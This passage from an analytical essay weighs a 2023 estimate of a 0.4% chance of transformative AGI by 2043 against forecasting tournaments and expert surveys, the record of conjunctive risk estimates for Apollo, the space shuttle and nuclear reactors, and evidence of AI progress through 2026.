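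The same superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by January 1, 2043, and a 60% chance by 2100. The 12% is a direct estimate for the same date that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, and it is thirty times their 0.4%. It falls just inside the range of the contest judges' estimates.

The XPT superforecasters answered questions about four different targets:

| Target | Superforecasters' median |
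|---|---|
| One AI system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, as well as tests of expert knowledge, programming and learning a video game | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 |

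In 2022 and early 2023, a headline based on one tournament's superforecasters could have said that advanced AI was more likely than not within forty years, or that transformative AI was very unlikely within fifty. Much of that spread is reasonable, because an AI can pass tests without being cheap enough to replace workers, and replacing workers may not produce 15% growth. The tournament's 13% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with the 40% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a few months later. The wording, the change of people, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may each have contributed to the difference.

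The survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues offers a stricter test, because its two targets have a logical order. Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job. Full automation of occupations should therefore be feasible no later than full automation of tasks. But the researchers' median date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after their median date for tasks, 2047.

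This framing effect may arise because a question about tasks makes people think of benchmarks, while one about occupations makes them think of surgeons, plumbers and reluctant employers. The effect doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. The question about tasks may have led people to forget the difficult parts of jobs, or the question about occupations may have led them to consider obstacles unrelated to feasibility, such as slow adoption. Psychologists found the same ambiguity when they divided a broad event into named causes. A conjunctive forecaster faces the same problem when wording each milestone, since people may give very different probabilities to "AI can do the tasks" and "AI can do the jobs".

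More recent forecasts still depend on how the target is defined. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that can do jobs that are mainly non-physical. To qualify, the AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every such job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

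The experts' forecast is noticeably later without the assumption that such AI arrives this century. Under that assumption, they put the chance of its arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These results are approximate because the calculation multiplies medians from different questions.

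The panel also forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. Someone who expects the technology in 2045 but several years of argument about it should therefore answer with a later date. This format can confuse the people who report the results as well as those who answer. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error over a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements.

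We can use Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers to estimate how much the 2026 wording matters. The panel's target doesn't require robots, which removes a factor of 60%. It requires AI to be on sale but not in use on a vast scale, which removes the 46% for chips and power. It also allows AI to cost $125 an hour instead of $25, which raises the chance of a low enough running cost from 21% to 28%, based on the bell curve used earlier for an AGI's computing needs. Together these changes raise the 0.4% about fivefold, to 2%.

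The median expert's answers imply a chance of about 25% by the start of 2043, interpolating between the figures for 2039 and 2050, which is still more than twelve times as high. The panel answered three years later, after rapid progress in AI, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders might have given other factors different values for an easier target. But on their own numbers, most of the gap comes from different expectations about algorithms, learning, cost and the risk of disruption, and the difference in wording explains only a modest part.

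## How conjunctive forecasts have fared

Jeff Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky in 2016 that only results can show whether multiplying stages misleads people. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he pointed out that Yudkowsky had cited just two failures, Silver's forecast about Trump and Kaufman's own about cryonics, and asked readers for more cases. The cryonics forecast is little help, since it may be decades before anyone knows whether doctors can revive frozen people.

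Kaufman gave the sales funnel as an example of the method working. A company can predict what share of its website's visitors will buy something by estimating what share look at a product, what share of those put it in their basket, and what share of those pay. If these are 30%, 10% and 40%, then 1.2% of visitors buy. Kaufman said such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall share directly, but he gave no figures for their accuracy.

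The company measures the 40% among people who have already filled a basket. These people are keener than the average visitor, but the figure already reflects that, so nobody has to guess at the effect. If the estimate is bad, the company finds out within days. AGI forecasters have neither advantage, and their position is closer to that of engineers who had to estimate the reliability of machines that had barely operated.

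### Moon landings and shuttle flights

A Moon mission succeeds only if many parts work. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones reports that a NASA analysis put Apollo's chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm and stopped the risk analysis. Apollo crews then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and every crew that set out for it came home.

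If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million. But the story behind the 5% figure is not well documented. NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces it with the words "Legend has it". NASA (2018) confirms that engineers tried to estimate Apollo's risk in the 1960s and that the agency dropped the method because people thought the results were too high, but it gives no number. The estimate may also describe an early design. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, NASA changed the spacecraft's atmosphere and many of its materials.

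When the list is long, small mistakes can produce an error of this size. Suppose a mission needs 1,000 parts to work, and an engineer gives each a 99.7% chance. Multiplying these gives the mission a 5% chance of success. If the true figure for each part is 99.99%, the mission's chance is 90%, although the engineer was off by less than a third of a percentage point on each part.

With the space shuttle, the errors went the other way. NASA needed a risk estimate because the shuttle was to launch a probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA set that record aside and used "engineering judgment" to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A separate internal analysis estimated a probability of 1 in 100,000 for the booster failure that later destroyed Challenger. Managers estimated the probability of losing a whole shuttle at 1 in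 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

The shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. That record favours the engineers' figure over the managers' by about 260,000 to 1. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman asked why the two groups disagreed so enormously if judgement was a good substitute for statistics.

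Risk assessments for new rockets have shown a milder version of the same optimism. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) notes that new rockets have failed far more often on early flights than these assessments predicted. The assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed most of its faults, so they leave out the undiscovered faults that can make an early flight fail. A forecast built from a long list of requirements can therefore overstate the chance of success as well as understate it.

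### Reactor accidents

A serious accident at a nuclear power plant is a conjunctive event, because the reactor core suffers serious damage only if something goes wrong and several safety systems then fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each path to an accident and add up the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full assessment of this kind in October 1975, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*.

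The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a plant has three backup pumps and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake, all three fail together about 1 time in 1,000, so assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of about a thousand.

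Engineers knew from the start that failures are not always independent. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* used failure rates and repair times for individual components as inputs, with special techniques for failures that shared a cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later reported that most recent assessments had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. Several countries now pool their records of these failures through a project that Stiller, Chatri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*.

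Experts disagreed about whether the 1975 results were too high or too low. Harold Lewis, who led a review for the NRC, said on the television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that his group had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. Like Lewis's review, it found that the study understated the uncertainty, and it calculated that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

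The reactor accident record offers a rough test. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used the most cautious of the usual estimates, one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years, so that estimate implied about one case. There had been three to five: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, which counts as one or three because three of its reactors suffered core damage.

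If Fukushima counts once, the excess could easily be chance. With 1 to 1.5 cases expected, three or more would occur 8% to 19% of the time. If it counts three times, five or more cases would occur less than 2% of the time, but that calculation treats the three reactors as independent, when the same earthquake and tsunami struck them all. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a given year, multiplying would put the chance of core damage at all three in the same year at one in a trillion. Sornette and colleagues point out that standard assessments consider one reactor at a time and largely neglect how one failure can set off others.

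The gap is wider for large releases of radioactive material. Sornette and colleagues calculated that the estimates implied about 0.1 such releases by 2011, but at least two had occurred. One was at Chernobyl, where the reactor was a different type from those the estimates describe, and the evidence is much weaker if Chernobyl is excluded.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report that statistical studies have almost universally found that risk assessments dramatically underestimate accidents. Risk assessment specialists reply that their work often covers only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant. On this view, the calculation may be right for the accidents it includes, and the error is to read it as the risk of any accident, which ignores disjunctive paths.

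The NRC has a different objection. Its review of assessments for 61 American reactors found an average risk of core damage of about 5 in 100,000 a year. The American record of one accident in about 3,840 years of operation works out to roughly 3 in 10,000, six times higher. But a single accident is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The NRC adds that reactors differ from one another and that operators have changed them, often because of earlier accidents, so the historical average does not describe the plants running now. This is reasonable, but it makes the assessments hard to test, since every accident leads to changes that make the record out of date.

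### Measured rates and judgement

Reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they added up many paths to an accident. Even so, core damage was perhaps two to five times as common as their cautious figure implied. The shuttle managers replaced a measured rate with a judgement, and their figure for losing a shuttle was about 1,500 times too low. Using measured rates limits how far a forecaster's outlook can move the individual numbers, although the total can still be wrong.

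Most of the ten probabilities in the 2023 paper are judgements, and nobody has a failure rate for attempts to invent AGI algorithms. Nuclear regulators share records of joint failures, but nobody has similar data on how often AGI milestones succeed or fail together.

The engineering cases don't provide a correction factor for AGI. If the true probability were five times the estimate, it would be 2%, still well below the contest judges' range. For the true probability to be 10%, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 25. Engineers relying on judgement have made larger errors, but in both directions.

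### The 2023 factors in late 2026

Nobody can score the 0.4% forecast until 2043 unless transformative AGI arrives first, but evidence about several of its factors has emerged in the first three and a half years.

The 60% for algorithms now looks low, judging by work done on a computer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin said that the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that this length was doubling every four months. The Remote Labor Index, a broader measure, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

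That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, and the forecast window has sixteen years left. But the milestone requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task, and the best agent still fell short on most of these projects, even though none of them required physical work.

The mixed evidence on learning fits Sanders's view that AI learns slowly where feedback comes from the real world. Wiblin reports that the density of feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. A computer can immediately check whether a program works, so developers can let a model make many attempts and reinforce the successful ones. In 2026, models were still struggling with messier work such as running a shop or a café, which involved dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

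Recent progress challenges the running-cost factor most. Running 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, the middle of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range for the brain, would have cost about $750,000 an hour at 2023 prices. Coding agents sell for far less than that, and Wiblin estimates that Anthropic charges more than twice what its AI costs to run. AI therefore does at least one kind of skilled work with a tiny fraction of the computation in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's central guess. They could reply that these models are not AGI and that the missing abilities may be the ones that need the most computation. Even so, someone making the estimate afresh in 2026 would have good reason to centre the range much lower.

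The price of hardware has moved the other way. The rent for an H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026, to slightly above its level two years earlier. By contrast, Wiblin says the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, a pace that gives a hundredfold improvement in 13 years. He attributes the rise in rent to AI's usefulness growing faster than the supply of chips. If he is right, success at one milestone made another harder, because better algorithms increased demand for chips and so became more expensive to run. Critics of the 2023 paper mostly looked for cases where success at one milestone makes another easier.

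Construction is growing fast, but from a small base compared with what the definition requires. Wiblin put the large technology companies' AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion and said that the world's supply of AI computation was tripling every year. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year. If that rate lasted until 2043, there would be about 18 times as many. That might be more than enough if replacing a worker takes a few chips, but far too few if it takes thousands.

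As for derailment, pressure to restrain AI has grown, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a 2026 statement calling for an international effort to work out ways of managing the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If one such model appeared each year until 2043, 90-day waits would add up to about four years. That could push AGI past the deadline if it would otherwise have arrived shortly before 2043, but probably not if it was due much earlier.

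By mid-2026, no war had cut off the supply of AI chips and no depression had caused investment to collapse. If the risk from all five kinds of derailment were spread evenly over the window, the chance of avoiding them would have risen from 38% in mid-2023 to 45% by December 2026, because less time would remain for one to happen. That would raise the total probability only from 0.40% to 0.48%. The true gain is probably smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of war and regulation to grow as AGI came closer.

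The next table shows how a reader impressed by progress in software might revise the estimate. The numbers in the last column are illustrative, except the one for derailment, which comes from the calculation above.

| Factor | 2023 paper | Illustrative revision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| Learning | 40% | 80% |
| Running cost | 16% | 60% |
| Robots | 60% | 60% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 46% |
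| Avoiding all five derailments | 38% | 45% |
| **Total** | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The total is more than thirteen times the original but still below the judges' range. To reach 11%, the reader would also have to raise the probability for robots to 80% and for chips and power to 70%. Progress in software is only indirect evidence for raising those probabilities.

### The four difficult tasks

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the algorithms for AGI a 60% chance of being invented. To explain why they went no higher, they reviewed four tasks that should have been far easier than AGI but that AI had not mastered after years of effort: walking, simulating a worm, driving and radiology. They concluded that something fundamental was missing.

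Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's most detailed example was driving. They collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive, and 27 had proved too early. Several companies had given up, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it was not obvious that AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people even by 2043. They added in a footnote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. By 2025 Waymo, the market leader, was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in American cities. Driving jobs had not disappeared, and Waymo served only certain areas, but the long run of failed predictions was a poor guide to the next few years.

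Robots have also become better at walking. In 2023 the best ones relied on hand-written control programs, while those that used neural networks shuffled slowly or tripped on flat floors. In April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes, with stops to change its batteries. Running along a road is still a long way from cooking, nursing or plumbing, which require skilled hands and the ability to cope with unfamiliar places. The 60% estimate for cheap, capable robots depends much more on those abilities than on running.

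Radiology supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. By 2025 regulators had approved hundreds more, and hospitals were still short of staff. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote an AI developer who explained that radiologists also discuss their findings with other doctors, recognise conditions they have seen only once, and work in hospitals that guard their data closely. These problems include both limits of the software and obstacles to using it, and the paper's definition of transformative AGI requires people to overcome both.

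The worm *C. elegans* is the least important example. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped their connections, but a decade of work on the OpenWorm project had not produced a simulation that could crawl or eat. In 2024 a team in Beijing published a simulated worm that moves towards a target in a realistic zigzag. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect AGI to come from brain simulation. They used the worm only to illustrate how hard it is to reproduce what even tiny brains do. But AI learned to complete freelance projects without anyone solving that problem, so the failure to simulate the worm was weak evidence about AGI algorithms.

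### Forecasts of AI progress since 2023

Other forecasters also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

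| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
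| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most. He attributes his early errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued.

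This record is a reason to distrust low estimates of what AI software will be able to do. It is most relevant to Sanders's view that AI would speed up its own development only modestly, which influenced several of the ten factors. But the forecasts cover a short period and mostly concern software, and the table leaves out the correct prediction by Todd and most other forecasters that there would be no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

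Forecasts in an earlier tournament showed a similar split. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto found no overall bias in either direction. He warned that some of the measures other than benchmarks had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for instance, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

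Whether AI can do nearly all work at $25 an hour depends on the slowest requirement to be met, so fast progress in capabilities does not settle the claim by itself. AI that excels at mathematics and programming still falls short if it cannot cook or repair a roof, or if only a few thousand copies exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected "stunning advancements" in AI within twenty years.

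A high score also doesn't show that AI is reliable enough to do a job. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that AI completes half the time. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that AI always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. An employer could give AI much of this kind of work but would still need people for the third it never completes.

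### What the outcome in 2043 can settle

The outcome in 2043 will be strong evidence against the 0.4% estimate if transformative AGI exists by then, but only weak evidence for it otherwise. A forecast gains support in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If transformative AGI exists by 2043, the evidence will favor a 10% forecast over a 0.4% forecast by 25 to 1 (10 / 0.4). If it doesn't, the evidence will favor the 0.4% forecast by about 1.1 to 1 (99.6 / 90).

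| Forecast compared with 0.4% | Transformative AGI by 2043 | No transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 to 1 in favour of 10% | 1.1 to 1 in favour of 0.4% |
| 45% | 113 to 1 in favour of 45% | 1.8 to 1 in favour of 0.4% |

Someone who initially thought that 10% and 0.4% were equally likely to be the right forecast would be 96% confident in the 10% if AGI arrived, but only 53% confident in the 0.4% if it did not. Even if 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that the outcome will slightly favour the 0.4% forecast. Thirty-two independent events of this kind would all have to fail to happen to favour 0.4% as strongly as a single success would favour 10%.

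The same arithmetic applies to Kaufman's request for more cases. A forecaster who multiplies ten conditions usually predicts that something won't happen, and usually it doesn't. A long record of such successes is weak evidence of whether the probabilities should have been 0.4% or 10%, so a fair collection would need many events. It would also have to include events where the unlikely thing didn't happen, because people remember cases like Trump's nomination and the Moon landings, where it did.

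Some milestones in a conjunctive forecast can be tested before its deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first three factors give a 3.8% chance that the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs will all arrive by 2043. If all three are in place by 2035, a forecaster who had said 38% will already be ahead, having given that outcome ten times the probability they did, whether or not anyone has built the robots and factories. But if the algorithms never arrive, the other nine probabilities can't be scored, because they all assume that the algorithms exist.
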